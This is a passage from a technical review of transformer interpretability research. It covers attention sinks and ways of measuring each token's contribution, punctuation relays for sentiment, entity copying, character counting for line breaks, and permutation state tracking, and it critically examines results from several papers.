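where the cosine is 1 if the two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. The contribution weights of all sources sum to 1, and individual ones can be negative. The table applies the three measures to the head from the example, with the two later value vectors pointing the same way.

| Token | Attention weight | Weight × norm | Contribution weight, first value vector agrees with the others | Contribution weight, first value vector opposes them |
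|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.167 | −0.250 |
| Second | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.417 | 0.625 |
| Third | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.417 | 0.625 |

Cunningham and Cirone compared the measures by ranking tokens with each one, setting the value vectors of the highest or lowest ranked tokens to zero, and recording the change in perplexity, which rises as a model's predictions of the text get worse. In four open models, contribution weights gave the best ranking. Zeroing the value vectors of the tokens ranked highest by this measure worsened predictions the most, and zeroing those of the tokens ranked lowest worsened them the least.

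In Llama-3.1-8B, the first token's average share was 0.708 by raw attention weight, 0.159 by weight times norm, and 0.142 by contribution weight. Cunningham and Cirone say that including direction lowers the first token's share further in every model they tested, but their own figures for the 1B model show it rising from 0.147 to 0.243. Their three figures for the 3B model are also identical to those for the 8B model, which looks like a mistake. The large drop from the raw attention weight appears in every row of their results.

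They also used entropy to measure how widely the heads spread their weight. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives a number of tokens roughly comparable to the effective number of sources. In Llama-3.1-8B, this number is about 3 for attention weights with the first token included and about 14 without it. For contribution weights, it is 6 and 10. A sink can therefore make a head that combines a dozen tokens look as if it copies two or three.

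The effective length in *AdaRoPE* has the same weakness, because Wang and colleagues computed it from attention weights. A head that gives the first token 0.8 of its attention can't have an effective length above 1/0.8², or about 1.6. Their layer-29 head had an effective length between 1 and 2 on texts of every length, but we can't tell from this whether it was retrieving one item or using the first token as an attention sink.

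A model may still need a token that has a small contribution weight. In the main comparison, Cunningham and Cirone protected sinks from deletion. When they lifted the protection, deleting the tokens with the heaviest attention made the models collapse at once. Contribution weights ranked the sinks low, so deleting the highest-ranked tokens first left them in place, and performance declined more smoothly. But Qwen3-8B has several sinks, and most of the measures ranked them low. Deleting the lowest-ranked tokens first removed these sinks early and hurt the model.

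### Setting the sink's value to zero

Cunningham and Cirone found that perplexity in Llama-8B rose steadily as they scaled down the first token's value vector. They did this in layers 2 to 30, where the sink appears, on 128 passages of 1,024 tokens from a set of educational web pages. If the sink only absorbed spare attention weight, shrinking its value vector to nothing should have been harmless.

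Cunningham and Cirone hypothesize that the rise comes from the direction of the first token's value vector. The value vectors of ordinary tokens have an average cosine of about +0.2 with one another, but the first token's has a cosine of about −0.2 with the rest. Small contributions from many irrelevant tokens would add up along the direction those tokens share, and the sink's opposing vector would cancel part of the sum. A head's output is shortest when the sink has most of the weight but not all of it, which fits this hypothesis. When the sink's value vector was set to zero, the outputs of nearly idle heads fell into the narrow range of directions that ordinary tokens occupy, which also fits.

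Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, hold that the sink's value contributes nothing and that only its weight matters. If the first value vector is zero, the head's output can be rewritten as

(1 − weight on the sink) × (weighted average over all other tokens)

so the sink's weight works like a volume control for the head. They also set the first token's value to zero, but only after the model had read the prompt and stored its keys and values. They did it once in all heads and once only in those with an average weight above 0.75 on the first token. The table gives the scores on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions, and the average over nine tests.

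| Model | Where the first value is zero | MMLU | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | nowhere | 75.42 | 70.36 |
| Qwen3-8B | all heads | 50.27 | 64.10 |
| Qwen3-8B | heads above 0.75 | 75.46 | 70.38 |
| Qwen3-14B | nowhere | 79.05 | 66.91 |
| Qwen3-14B | all heads | 74.67 | 65.90 |
| Qwen3-14B | heads above 0.75 | 79.05 | 67.09 |

Zeroing all heads lowered the smaller model's MMLU score by 25 points, so it is hard to accept their description of the loss as negligible. The same model lost almost nothing on grade-school mathematics, so testing only that would have missed the effect. The bottom row for each model is much better evidence for their view. It suggests that the first token's value vector is dispensable in heads that attend mainly to that token.

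The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The attention weight on the sink can control the size of a head's output while the sink's short, opposing value vector also affects that output, mostly in heads that give the sink a moderate weight. The interventions also differ. The Llama experiment shrinks the value vector at position 1 during reading. Because position 1 can attend only to itself, this also changes its own state in later layers. Zeroing the stored values after reading avoids this.

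Neither experiment is evidence of copying from the text. When the first token is a fixed marker, as it normally is in Llama, its value vector is the same in every text. A rise in perplexity after zeroing it shows that the model depends on that constant vector.

### One term per source token

All the measures so far describe a head's whole output. To study sentiment, we need to know which tokens supplied it, and a token could supply all of the sentiment while adding little to the whole output.

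Sparse autoencoders are small networks that learn to rewrite an internal vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, which makes it possible to follow a single feature. In *Progress on Attention*, a set of preliminary notes from Anthropic, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the outputs of attention layers and found broadly interpretable features, including ones for induction.

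Such an autoencoder computes a feature's strength by taking the dot product of the heads' outputs with a learned vector e and adding a constant b. (A feature whose strength falls below a threshold counts as absent.) The heads' outputs are themselves weighted sums of value vectors, so one can multiply the whole thing out. With e(h) for the part of e that applies to head h,

strength at t = b + [term for position 1] + … + [term for position t]

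where the term for position i is the sum, over all heads h, of a(h,t,i) × (e(h) · v(h,i)). The split is exact provided one freezes the attention weights, which means treating them as given numbers.

These terms are the w(i) in the formula for the effective number of sources. If a feature for weather reports gets 2.0 from "rain", 1.8 from "cloud", 1.5 from "wind" and 1.7 from "storm", its effective number of sources is just under 4. A feature that predicts "Tuesday" as the next word might get 5.6 from an earlier "Tuesday" and 0.2 from each of two other tokens, for an effective number of 1.1.

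The sum over heads matters because a feature can be spread across several heads. When Jermyn and colleagues restricted each feature to a single head in a related kind of network, they usually needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy. A researcher who examined one head at a time could find a few weak terms in each and miss that they add up to a large total.

Freezing attention patterns hides why the model attended where it did. Jermyn and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question, where the model must choose which answer to attend to. Suppose a late head attends to the letter C and the model answers "C". The terms would show a single source, and the head does copy the letter. But the model needed the question and the text of the answers to choose C, and it used that information in the queries and keys. The answer is therefore aggregated, even though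 the frozen split gives it an effective number near 1. Jermyn and colleagues say that features of attention outputs do not help explain how attention patterns form.

Splitting the output into one term per token also hides the sink's influence on the other terms. If the weight on the first token fell from 0.8 to 0.4 and the other weights kept their proportions, each of those weights would triple, and so would their terms, but the first token's own term would stay close to zero.

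And, as with attention weights, a single large term may come from a relay.

### Masking the first position

Researchers often test whether a token matters by masking it, so that no later position can attend to it. Masking the first token does far more than remove its content.

In the example with weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, masking the first token raises the other two weights to 0.5 each. Before masking, the head's output has a length of 0.24 if the first value vector points in the same direction as the others and 0.16 if it points in the opposite direction. After masking, the length is 1.0, so removing a token that contributed very little makes the output four to six times as long. Zeroing the token's value instead would give a length of 0.20.

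When Barbero and colleagues removed the marker from Gemma 7B's input, attention spread much more evenly over the text. Changing a single word, "greatest" to "best", also had a much larger effect on the states at other positions without the marker than with it. Masking a sink therefore alters how the model combines all the other tokens, which is what a test for aggregation is meant to measure.

Barbero and colleagues trained a model with the marker always in first place. When they left the marker out, their measure of the sink fell from 90.84% to 0.05% and the loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56, which corresponds to a rise in perplexity from about 15 to about 1,900. The loss rose even though the marker contains no information about the text.

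Engineers had run into the problem earlier, when they tried to save memory by keeping only the most recent tokens. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* describes how perplexity jumped by orders of magnitude as soon as the first few tokens were dropped, and returned to its previous level when four of them were always kept.

If a sentiment probe fails after the opening word of each review is masked, the model may have been copying that word, or masking may have removed its attention sink. Swapping the opening word for another is a better test, because a token remains to receive the spare attention. If the model was copying, the sentiment feature late in the text should change to match the new word.

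### How far the sink follows position

A swap works only if the new token also becomes a sink, which depends on whether the sink is tied to the position or to the particular token.

In *Attention Needs to Focus*, Fu, Song and colleagues (2026) inserted the same mask token at a chosen position in the training texts. At position 2, the mask token replaced the first token as the sink, but when it was more than about 16 tokens from the start, the first token was the sink again. A token that never changes can therefore replace the first token as the sink, but only if it is nearby. One likely reason is that positions before the mask token can't attend to it, so the later it appears, the more positions need a different sink.

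*Active-Dormant Attention Heads* describes a smaller test on OLMo, which has no marker. When the words in "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." were shuffled, many heads in layer 24 still used whichever token came first as a sink, but they split the attention weight between it and the first punctuation mark. The test covers only one sentence and one layer, but it suggests that a token's position and identity both affect whether it becomes a sink.

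In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) traced how Llama 2 recognises the first token. The first attention layer marks the first token's state. A single neuron in a later feed-forward block responds to the mark by adding very large values to that state, and these values attract attention in the layers that follow.

A model can mark the first token because that token can attend only to itself, so a head's output there is just the token's own value vector. A long run of identical tokens produces nearly the same output, since the average of many copies of a vector is the vector itself. Llama 2 therefore marks the repeated tokens too, and they receive as much attention as a normal sink. When Fu, Song and colleagues fed models nothing but one repeated word, Llama 2 lost its distinct sink and spread its attention over the whole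 text. GPT-2, which adds a separate learned vector for each position to its input, kept the sink at position 1.

Not every transformer favors the first position as a sink. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) examined the image generator Stable Diffusion 3, where positions can also attend to later ones, and found that the first position was the strongest sink less than 0.1% of the time. Some newer language models have a built-in sink, a learned number in the softmax that absorbs attention weight and has no value vector. The first token may still act as a sink in these models. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) added a built-in sink to its model, and the first token remained the main sink in several heads.

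Where to make the swap in a swap test depends mainly on how the model was trained. Barbero and colleagues found that sinks form whether or not training includes a marker. In a model trained without one, any token in first place becomes the sink, so the opening word can be swapped fairly safely. In a model trained with the marker always in first place, one should leave the marker there and swap the token at position 2. In both cases, one should record the attention weight on position 1 before and after the swap, because a large change means the swap has disturbed the sink as well as the content.

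## Sentiment and names: when tokens in between take part

In the hand-built PARITY network, position 1 relayed a count that the previous layer had combined from the whole string. Trained language models also have relays, often tokens that mean nothing by themselves, such as commas. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) described an early case in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, while studying how small language models represent whether a text is positive or negative.

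Tigges and colleagues' main example uses short stories about two people with opposite tastes. One hates parties and avoids them, while the other loves parties and joins them. Both then receive an invitation to a gala, and the text ends with a phrase such as "Jack feels very". The researchers measured the difference between the model's logits (the scores it converts into probabilities) for "excited" and "nervous" as the next word. The final phrase names the first person in half of the stories and the second person in the other half, so a model that always copied the first attitude would be right only half the time. They used Pythia-2.8b, the smallest model that could do the task.

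Tigges and colleagues first traced which heads mattered and where they attended. At the end of the text, the most important heads attended mainly to the repeated name "Jack" and to "feels". Heads at those two positions attended most to the comma after "Jack loves parties", and less to the words of the phrase itself. They weighted the attention by the length of the value vectors, so an attention sink with a short value vector would not produce this pattern. The attitude seems to pass from the verb to the comma, then to the name and "feels", and from there to the last position.

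### Patching the phrase and its comma

To measure how much information passes through the comma, they took value vectors from a flipped story, in which the two people have swapped attitudes, and put them into the run on the original story. They froze the attention weights at their original values because the heads might otherwise have attended less to a comma whose content had changed.

| Value vectors taken from the flipped story | Change in the gap between "excited" and "nervous" |
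|---|---|
| The phrases ("Jack loves parties") and their commas | −75% |
| The phrases only, with the commas kept as they were | −38% |
| The commas only, with the phrases kept as they were | −37% |

A change of −100% could mean that the gap shrinks to zero or that it reverses completely. In another experiment in the same paper, a 75% drop came with a reversed answer in 97% of cases, which makes sense only if 100% means a complete reversal. If the table uses the same scale, replacing the commas alone moves the model more than a third of the way to the opposite answer, but on average not past the midpoint.

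The effects in the second and third rows add up to the effect in the first, so about half of this signal travels directly from the phrase and half through the comma. Without a relay at the comma, the second row would have matched the first and the third would have been zero. If everything had passed through the comma, the second row would have been zero. The sum also suggests that neither route can fully stand in for the other, since replacing just one would then have changed little. The missing quarter may come from "joins" and "avoids", which follow the comma and which the patches left alone.

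This experiment shows only that the comma relays sentiment, not that the model aggregates sentiment there, as Tigges and colleagues say. In the text before each comma, the two stories differ by just one word, "loves" or "hates". The comma could hold a copy of that word's attitude, in which case the model would be copying in several steps from verb to answer.

Their other task comes closer to aggregation. GPT-2 small, an older model from OpenAI, completes a film review that contains an adjective and a verb and ends with "This movie is". Two heads in layer 7 attend from this later "movie" to both the adjective and the verb, and heads in later layers use what they write there, so this relay has two sources. However, the adjective and the verb always agree in these reviews, so a relay that kept only one of them would produce the same answers. A review containing "brilliant" followed by "I hated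 it" would distinguish a relay that keeps both from one that keeps only one. The relay's effect is also small here, since patching what the two heads pass on through it changed the gap by 7% and 4%.

### More text in between

Tigges and colleagues then ended each preference phrase with a period and inserted irrelevant sentences about hats and bicycle rides after it. They patched the periods and the phrases separately and divided the periods' effect by the phrases' effect. The right-hand column converts this ratio into the periods' share of the combined effect, assuming that the two effects add up as they did for the commas.

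| Irrelevant tokens after each phrase | Effect of periods ÷ effect of phrases | Periods' share of both |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 | 22% |
| 10 | 0.63 | 39% |
| 18 | 0.92 | 48% |
| 22 | 1.15 | 53% |

Dilution of attention alone doesn't explain the rise, because extra tokens lower a head's weight on the phrase and on its period by the same factor, which leaves their ratio unchanged. The rise could mean that the periods matter more or that the phrases matter less, and the ratios alone don't show which. The inserted text also adds tokens that could act as relays, such as the "He" that starts the next sentence, and neither patch covers them. Tigges and colleagues call these results a first step, but the results do suggest that a test on very short texts will underestimate how much information passes through punctuation.

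### Commas in real reviews

For natural text, they used the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of one-sentence film reviews. They kept the reviews that contained a comma and that Pythia-2.8b classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. Then they removed the component of the model's states along the single direction that best separates positive from negative.

Removing the sentiment direction at every token lowered accuracy by 38 points and the gap between the two answers by 71%. Removing it only at the commas lowered accuracy by 18 points and the gap by 18%. Removing random directions changed both by less than 1%. Replacing the whole state at each comma with an average comma state lowered accuracy by 19 points and the gap by 17%, nearly the same as removing only the sentiment direction there.

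From these figures, Tigges and colleagues conclude that nearly half of the effect of sentiment information runs through the commas. That is true for accuracy (18 of 38 points, or 47%), but the commas account for only 25% of the effect on the gap (18 of 71). Elsewhere they prefer the gap because it registers changes too small to alter an answer. It would have been useful to also remove the direction at an equal number of other neutral words, such as "the", because sentiment might collect at any token that follows an emotive word.

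### What later work did to the claim

*LLaMAs Have Feelings Too (2025)* reports that, in probes on Meta's Llama models, the last token is not consistently the most informative for sentiment. This fits the idea that earlier positions hold sentiment information.

In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025), Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues tested whether three models rely on punctuation tokens: GPT-2 small, a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. They fine-tuned each model to answer simple logic questions, such as whether Harry is round, given that Harry is tall and tall people are round. To test whether punctuation was necessary, they set the states at all periods and question marks to zero in a single layer. To test whether it was sufficient, they zeroed the states at all other tokens instead. Punctuation was both necessary and sufficient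 in five of GPT-2's twelve layers, one of DeepSeek's 24, and none of Gemma's.

Part of the GPT-2 result may be trivial, because the question mark ends the prompt in Chauhan and colleagues' example, and that position has to contain the answer late in the network. In layer 4 of GPT-2, the question mark was sufficient when they zeroed every other token, but accuracy was low when they zeroed only the periods. Strangely, keeping more of the input made the model worse. They suggest that the extra tokens dilute the question mark, but the difference could equally be an artefact of zeroing nearly all the states.

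Their swaps between texts are better evidence. They took the state at the first period of one text, put it into the run on another, and asked about the fact stated just before that period in the original text. DeepSeek's answer matched that fact just over 20% of the time when the swap was made in the early layers, about 60% at layer 4, and 20% again in later layers. The match rate in GPT-2 also peaked at layer 4. In both models, swapping the words of the first sentence without the period worked well in the earliest layers but lost much of its effect by layer 4. This is the pattern to expect if information moves from the words to the period. In Gemma, swapping the period had almost no effect.

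The relay at punctuation therefore seems real in some models and may be absent in others. Chauhan and colleagues suspect that Gemma differs because it has a longer context window or because Google trained it to imitate a larger model, but three models are too few to tell. They also fine-tuned the models differently, updating all of GPT-2's parameters but only small added components in the other two.

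*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks (2026)* trains decoders to reconstruct a whole five-word list or a two-clause sentence from the state at its period, and then replaces single words within that encoding. This suggests that the state at one punctuation mark can hold several tokens at once, which the party stories could not establish. But a separately trained decoder shows only what is present at the period, and the language model may still take the words from their own positions.

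### Copying a name without help from the context

With sentiment, the token in between holds a version of the content. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a case in which the tokens in between matter but mostly don't hold the content. The experiments used one model, the 36-layer Qwen3-8B-Base, and 100 famous names, half of them one token long and half two. Each prompt stated a name in one of five templates and then asked for it. One template, for example, said that the name printed on a badge is "Tolkien".

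Their main tool removes the attention from one position to another by setting that attention weight to zero after the softmax. Unlike masking, this leaves all other weights unchanged. It has the same effect as setting the value vector to zero for that pair of positions only.

With this tool they located the layers that do the copying. When they let the last position draw on the name only within a window of 8, 10 or 12 consecutive layers, windows in the first half of the network never produced the name. Windows in the second half did, with one strong group around layer 20 and another near the end. Cutting the attention to the name in windows of eight layers did the most damage in roughly the same two groups. (For the first of these experiments, they left out names that the model got wrong as soon as the other tokens lost access to the name.)

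He and colleagues then let the last position attend to the name in every layer but blocked all the other tokens, which they call context tokens, from doing so. Although the name was still available to copy, almost half of the outputs identified the right person in different words, such as "George" for "Orwell". The researchers also count "J. R. R. Tolkien" for "Tolkien" as inexact, so some of these failures are mild.

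In two of the templates, the model often failed to identify the person at all. One lists an apple, a mouse, a name and a flute, and asks which is the person's name. When the name was "Nobel", the model answered "Mouse". In both templates, the last position's attention to the name had dropped sharply in the late layers. When He and colleagues set only those attention weights back to their earlier values, almost all outputs again referred to the right person, so the context tokens had been affecting where the last position attended.

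### Restoring two layers at a time

For the same two templates, He and colleagues next restored the context tokens' attention to the name in only two layers at a time: 5 and 6, 12 and 13, or 19 and 20. Each pair substantially raised the rate of exact copies. Layers 5 and 6 helped most overall, although the last position could not fetch the name in any window of layers that early. They summarise this as needing one or two layers, but all the restorations they describe use two.

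So the late layers depend on something that passes from the name to the context tokens early on. That something could be the name itself, in which case the context tokens would be relays like the commas. To test this, He and colleagues reversed the cut. The context tokens could attend to the name in all layers, and the last position could attend to the context tokens but not to the name. Almost all outputs now had the wrong name or no name, so the context tokens do not hold enough of the name for the model to reproduce it.

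They found one exception. When the prompt described the person right after the name, as in "a physicist" after "Einstein", the number of correct answers rose substantially, though most were still wrong. Mismatched descriptions did not help, and "a human" hardly did. They infer that a description can store the name if the description is accurate and closely associated with the person. They chose descriptions that fit many people so that the model couldn't guess the name, but a model prompted for a physicist's name may well output "Einstein" anyway. Guessing would also explain why a wrong profession didn't help and "a human" hardly did, so all of their results with descriptions fit guessing as well as storage. Blocking the description's attention to the name would distinguish the two, because the model could still use the description to guess the name, but the description could no longer store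 it.

The reversed cut shows that the context tokens are not sufficient, but they might still hold part of what an exact copy requires, such as the form in which the name appeared. In the three templates where the model still found the right person, attention to the name hardly changed, but many copies were inexact. However, He and colleagues tracked only the highest attention in each layer, so they could have missed a drop in a single head.

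Such a head may exist. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found two sets of heads that copy text in parallel. One set copies the next token exactly, and the other copies the meaning of a whole word. With the 32 strongest exact-copying heads disabled, Llama-2-7B paraphrased a sentence that it would otherwise have repeated verbatim. Producing "George" in place of "Orwell" looks like the same effect, though nobody has yet shown that cutting the context tokens' attention disables the exact-copying heads in Qwen.

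The meaning-copying heads are also a clear example of copying after aggregation. They attend to the *last* token of a word, for instance "ane" in "windowpane", which Llama splits into three tokens. Feucht and colleagues took the output of single heads just before such a word was due to be repeated and inserted it into a run on scrambled text. They identified the heads that raised the probability of the word's second token, one step beyond the next prediction. For random tokens that don't form a word, the largest such effect was at most a third as big. These heads therefore seem to carry the whole word.

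### Address and content

A token that helps select the source can be essential to a copy even though its own content never reaches the output. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026) isolated this role in the induction circuit in *The Token Before the Value Is the Key*. If a text contains "Anna Oslo" and "Anna" appears again later, the model predicts "Oslo". The first "Anna" contributes to the key at the position of "Oslo". That key lets attention find the position, and the value there supplies the content.

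They disrupted the step that carries "Anna" into the next position, then restored only the original key at "Oslo". In Qwen3.5-4B, the disruption reduced the model's preference for the right answer over a distractor by 1.44 logits, and restoring the key recovered 1.42 of them. Across the models they tested, most of which were small hybrids of attention and other kinds of layers, the recovery ranged from 83% to about 100%. Restoring the value at that position, or the later query, recovered much less, so "Anna" was needed mainly as part of the key that the later query matches.

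In the Qwen3-8B study, the context tokens probably act on the other side of the match, the query at the last position. In one version of the window experiment, the name's position held an unrelated name in the layers outside the chosen window. Letting those layers attend to the wrong name generally raised the success rate, especially for late windows, although one would expect it to interfere. Early attention to a position seems to help later layers retrieve what is there, even when the content has changed.

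The patterns call for different comparisons, and the table gives the one that identifies each.

| Pattern | Comparison | Identifying result |
|---|---|---|
| Direct copy | Swap the value of the source token, keep the tokens in between and all attention weights | The answer follows the source |
| Relay | Swap the value of the token in between, keep the source and all attention weights | The answer follows the token in between |
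| Relay that holds a summary | Fill the relay from texts that each change one earlier word | Several different words each shift the answer |
| Token needed only for selection | Cut its attention to the source, then restore only the attention weights of the later position | The copy fails, then returns |

The first two comparisons can both succeed on the same text, as they did for the party stories, so the third is needed to tell copying from aggregation. It works only if the earlier words can conflict. In the fourth row, freezing the attention weights from the start would hide the pattern.

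## Line length and shuffled objects: two quantities built up over a sequence

The number of characters on a line depends on the length of every word on it, and the order of a few objects after a series of shuffles depends on every shuffle. In the party stories and the film reviews, by contrast, a single emotive word could in principle determine the answer. Researchers have studied how trained transformers track both quantities, and in each case the evidence favours aggregation, though for different reasons.

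To predict text wrapped to a fixed width, such as old emails, source code and court rulings, a model has to predict a newline token whenever the next word would not fit on the line. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They removed the newlines from ordinary prose and rewrapped it to widths from 15 to 150 characters, breaking each line at the last word boundary that fit. By the third line of a text, the model predicted the newlines in the right places with high probability.

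The main example has a line width of 50 characters, which the model can only infer from the earlier lines. The current line reads "element with atomic number 13, also called". It is 42 characters long, so 8 are left. The next word, "aluminum", needs 9 including the space before it, so the model should predict a newline. If the atomic number were 50, the next word would be "tin", which fits. The model receives only an identifying number for each token, so it must learn each token's length in training.

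Gurnee and colleagues traced the prediction through four steps:

- The initial encoding of each token already reflects its length in characters.
- Attention heads in the first two layers turn these lengths into a count for the current line.
- Other heads compare the count with the width of earlier lines, which gives the number of characters remaining.
- Late in the network, the model compares that number with the length of the word it would otherwise predict.

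The model represents the count as a position on a twisting curve, rather than as a number that grows along one direction. The average states for each count from 1 to 150 lie on this curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variance. The curve keeps the vectors for neighbouring counts similar while separating those for distant counts. On a straight line, the model would need either enormous vectors or very small gaps between counts. A head can also rotate the curve, and the comparison with the line width relies on this rotation.

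### How the heads count characters

A head that spreads its attention evenly over the line outputs the average token length, which doesn't determine the line's length without the number of tokens. A head can instead produce an output proportional to the total length if it gives each token since the preceding newline the same fixed weight and gives the newline, whose value vector is zero, the remaining weight. With a weight of 0.02 per token, a line of 42 characters produces 0.02 × 42 = 0.84, and a line of 84 characters produces 1.68.

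The real heads are cruder. Each one attends only to the newline for the first few tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over a limited number of recent tokens. One first-layer head attends to the newline for about four tokens, then to the previous four to eight tokens. While it attends to the newline, it pushes the count towards four tokens' worth of text, or about 16 characters at four characters per token. Once the newline is out of range, the current token must be about twelve tokens into the line, and the head pushes the count towards 48 characters. It then adjusts this estimate up if the tokens it attends to are longer than average, or down if they are shorter.

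Other heads stop attending to the newline at other distances, so together they cover the whole line. Each first-layer head's output lies almost along one direction, and the sum of several heads' outputs traces out the curve. Second-layer heads work similarly but also use the first layer's estimate, which makes the count more precise. In an archival version of the paper, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) add that attention heads affect the count four times as much as the feed-forward blocks do.

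### Counting tokens or adding up their lengths

A head's output therefore depends on the distance to the newline, measured in tokens, and on the lengths of the tokens in between. Only the lengths require the model to combine the content of many tokens. The distance isn't copied from the newline's content either, because in the first layer a newline has the same value vector on every line, like the fixed marker at the start of a text. Later layers get the distance only from the attention weight on the newline.

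Tokens average about 4.5 characters, and suppose their lengths have a standard deviation of 2.5. Ten tokens into a line, a model using the distance alone would estimate the count at 45 characters and typically miss by 2.5 × √10, or about 8. Researchers usually score such estimates by R², the share of the variance in the true count that they explain. Even with such errors, the distance alone gives an R² of about 0.94 if counts are spread evenly from 1 to 150.

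This estimate serves the same purpose here as a copy baseline does elsewhere. The five most important first-layer heads had an R² of 0.93, which is therefore not evidence that they add up lengths. Eleven heads from the first two layers had 0.97, and a linear probe on the whole state after the second layer reached 0.985. The distance alone could match 0.985 only if token lengths had a standard deviation of about 1.3, which seems too low for English text.

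The better evidence comes from the model's weights. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the initial encodings of all tokens of each length, multiplied the averages by a head's value and output matrices, and compared the results with their probes' directions for each count. Tokens longer than about four characters pushed the count up, and shorter ones pushed it down. This analysis uses the head's matrices, so it doesn't depend on long lines happening to contain more tokens.

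A minimal pair would test the same thing using only the model's output. One could replace a short token in the current line with a long one, keeping the number of tokens the same. A model that only counted tokens would break the line where it did before, while a model that added up their lengths would break it earlier.

### From the count to the line break

The model computes the length of each line in much the same way as the running count, though with a partly different set of heads, and stores it at the newline that ends the line. The newline relays this aggregated quantity to later positions, where the model needs it to determine how wide the text is.

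The heads that the paper calls boundary heads compare the count with the width through their attention scores. The query comes from the current position and reflects the count, while the key comes from an earlier newline and reflects the width. Gurnee and colleagues report that the vectors for a count and for the same width have a cosine similarity of only about 0.25 in the residual stream. After the head's query and key matrices rotate them, the vector for a count is almost perfectly aligned with the vector for a slightly larger width. The head therefore attends to the newline most strongly when the line is nearly full, whatever the width. A randomly chosen head in the same layer showed almost no such structure.

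The model needs several boundary heads because a single head's output is similar with 5 characters remaining and with 17. Each head responds most strongly at a different distance from the end of the line, and the sum of their outputs distinguishes all the distances.

By the last part of the network, the number of remaining characters and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular directions, so a single threshold on a weighted sum can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, this weighted sum had an AUC of 0.91. If you pick one place where a newline is due and one where it isn't, the first gets the higher score in 91% of such pairs. Some of the errors come from the model predicting the wrong next word.

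### Changing the count and changing the marker

To test whether the model uses the count, Gurnee and colleagues edited the states at one early layer to remove the directions that encode it. The model's predictions got much worse where the next token was a newline and hardly changed elsewhere. As a control, they removed random directions.

They also changed the count without changing the text. At the end of the "aluminum" line, they subtracted the average state for a count of 42 and added the average state for some other count. They did this in three early layers and at the last two tokens, because both tokens feed into the prediction. Changing the state within the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line. The same kind of substitution worked on the number of remaining characters.

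These experiments show that the model uses the count, but not how the model obtains it. The results would be the same if the model had copied the count from another token. The evidence for aggregation comes from the analysis of the counting heads.

Another experiment targeted the marker, using the string @@, which shows where counting might have to restart in the lists of changes that programmers exchange. Gurnee and colleagues had noticed that some heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous one attend to this string instead. Inserting it into the "aluminum" text without changing the line's length made those heads attend to it as well as to the newline, and disrupted the prediction of a line break. They then tried 180 two-character strings. Most lowered the probability of a newline moderately from 0.79, but a few, nearly all related to code, lowered it a lot. The strings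 that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to lower it more.

The experiment would not have changed a plain sum of the characters between two newlines, so it confirms that the result depends on which token the heads treat as the start. But the affected heads attend from newline to newline, so the experiment may be better evidence about the width of finished lines than about the running count.

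In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found a similar curve in the open model Llama-3.1-8B. The model's line breaks were off by 13.5 characters on average. Removing the three directions that best capture the count in layer 5 made this error much larger at every width tested, while removing three random directions had little effect. The linear probe for the count had an R² of only 0.86, and the distance to the newline could probably predict the count equally well, so the probe alone doesn't show that Llama adds up token lengths.

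Todd and colleagues also fine-tuned the model to make the curve more regular, without training it on the line breaks. This reduced the average miss to 7.3 characters. But when they put only the improved count into the original model, the average miss fell just to 12.9 characters, so fine-tuning must have changed something else that later layers use. The directions a probe finds can be necessary for a task and still leave out much of what the model uses to do it.

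The comparison between a current position and a target seems to be common. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026) reports it in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct when the model had to write a sentence of a fixed length ending in a given word. The paper describes the same geometric pattern as the earlier work and reports the mechanism in other tasks, including some where the model has to infer the target length from context.

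### Shuffling three objects

A character count is a sum, so the order of the tokens doesn't affect it. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, chose a task where order matters. Each token is a permutation, which is an instruction for rearranging three or five objects, and after each token the model has to output the order of the objects so far. Here is a short example that starts from ABC:

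| Position | Instruction | Order afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Swap the first two objects | BAC |
| 2 | Swap the last two objects | BCA |
| 3 | Move the last object to the front | ABC |
| 4 | Swap the first two objects | BAC |

If instructions 1 and 2 trade places, the final order is CBA.

As with PARITY, knowing all the tokens but one doesn't help predict the result. If the missing instruction is equally likely to be any of the six permutations of three objects, all six final orders are equally likely. The copy baseline is therefore chance, 1 in 6 for three objects and 1 in 120 for five.

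Li and colleagues trained models from the Pythia and GPT-2 families on sequences of 100 permutations, and ran their main experiments on the 160-million-parameter Pythia. The models learned to give the right order almost every time on new sequences up to about the length they were trained on. Because the permutations are random, this accuracy proves that the models combine all of them. The paper considers four algorithms they might use to do this.

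A *sequential* algorithm works through the orders in the table one at a time, applying one more permutation in each layer. So a sequence of 100 permutations would need 99 layers, but the main model has twelve.

An *associative* algorithm combines neighbouring instructions before computing the arrangement of objects they act on. Instructions 1 and 2 together move the first object to the end. Instructions 3 and 4 together swap the last two objects. The next layer combines these two results, which turn ABC into BCA and then BAC, as before. The number of instructions covered doubles with each layer, so 100 permutations need only seven layers.

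A *parallel* algorithm finishes in a fixed number of layers, however long the sequence is. This is possible for three objects, where tracking two simple running totals is enough. For five objects, theorists expect the number of layers needed to grow with the logarithm of the sequence length.

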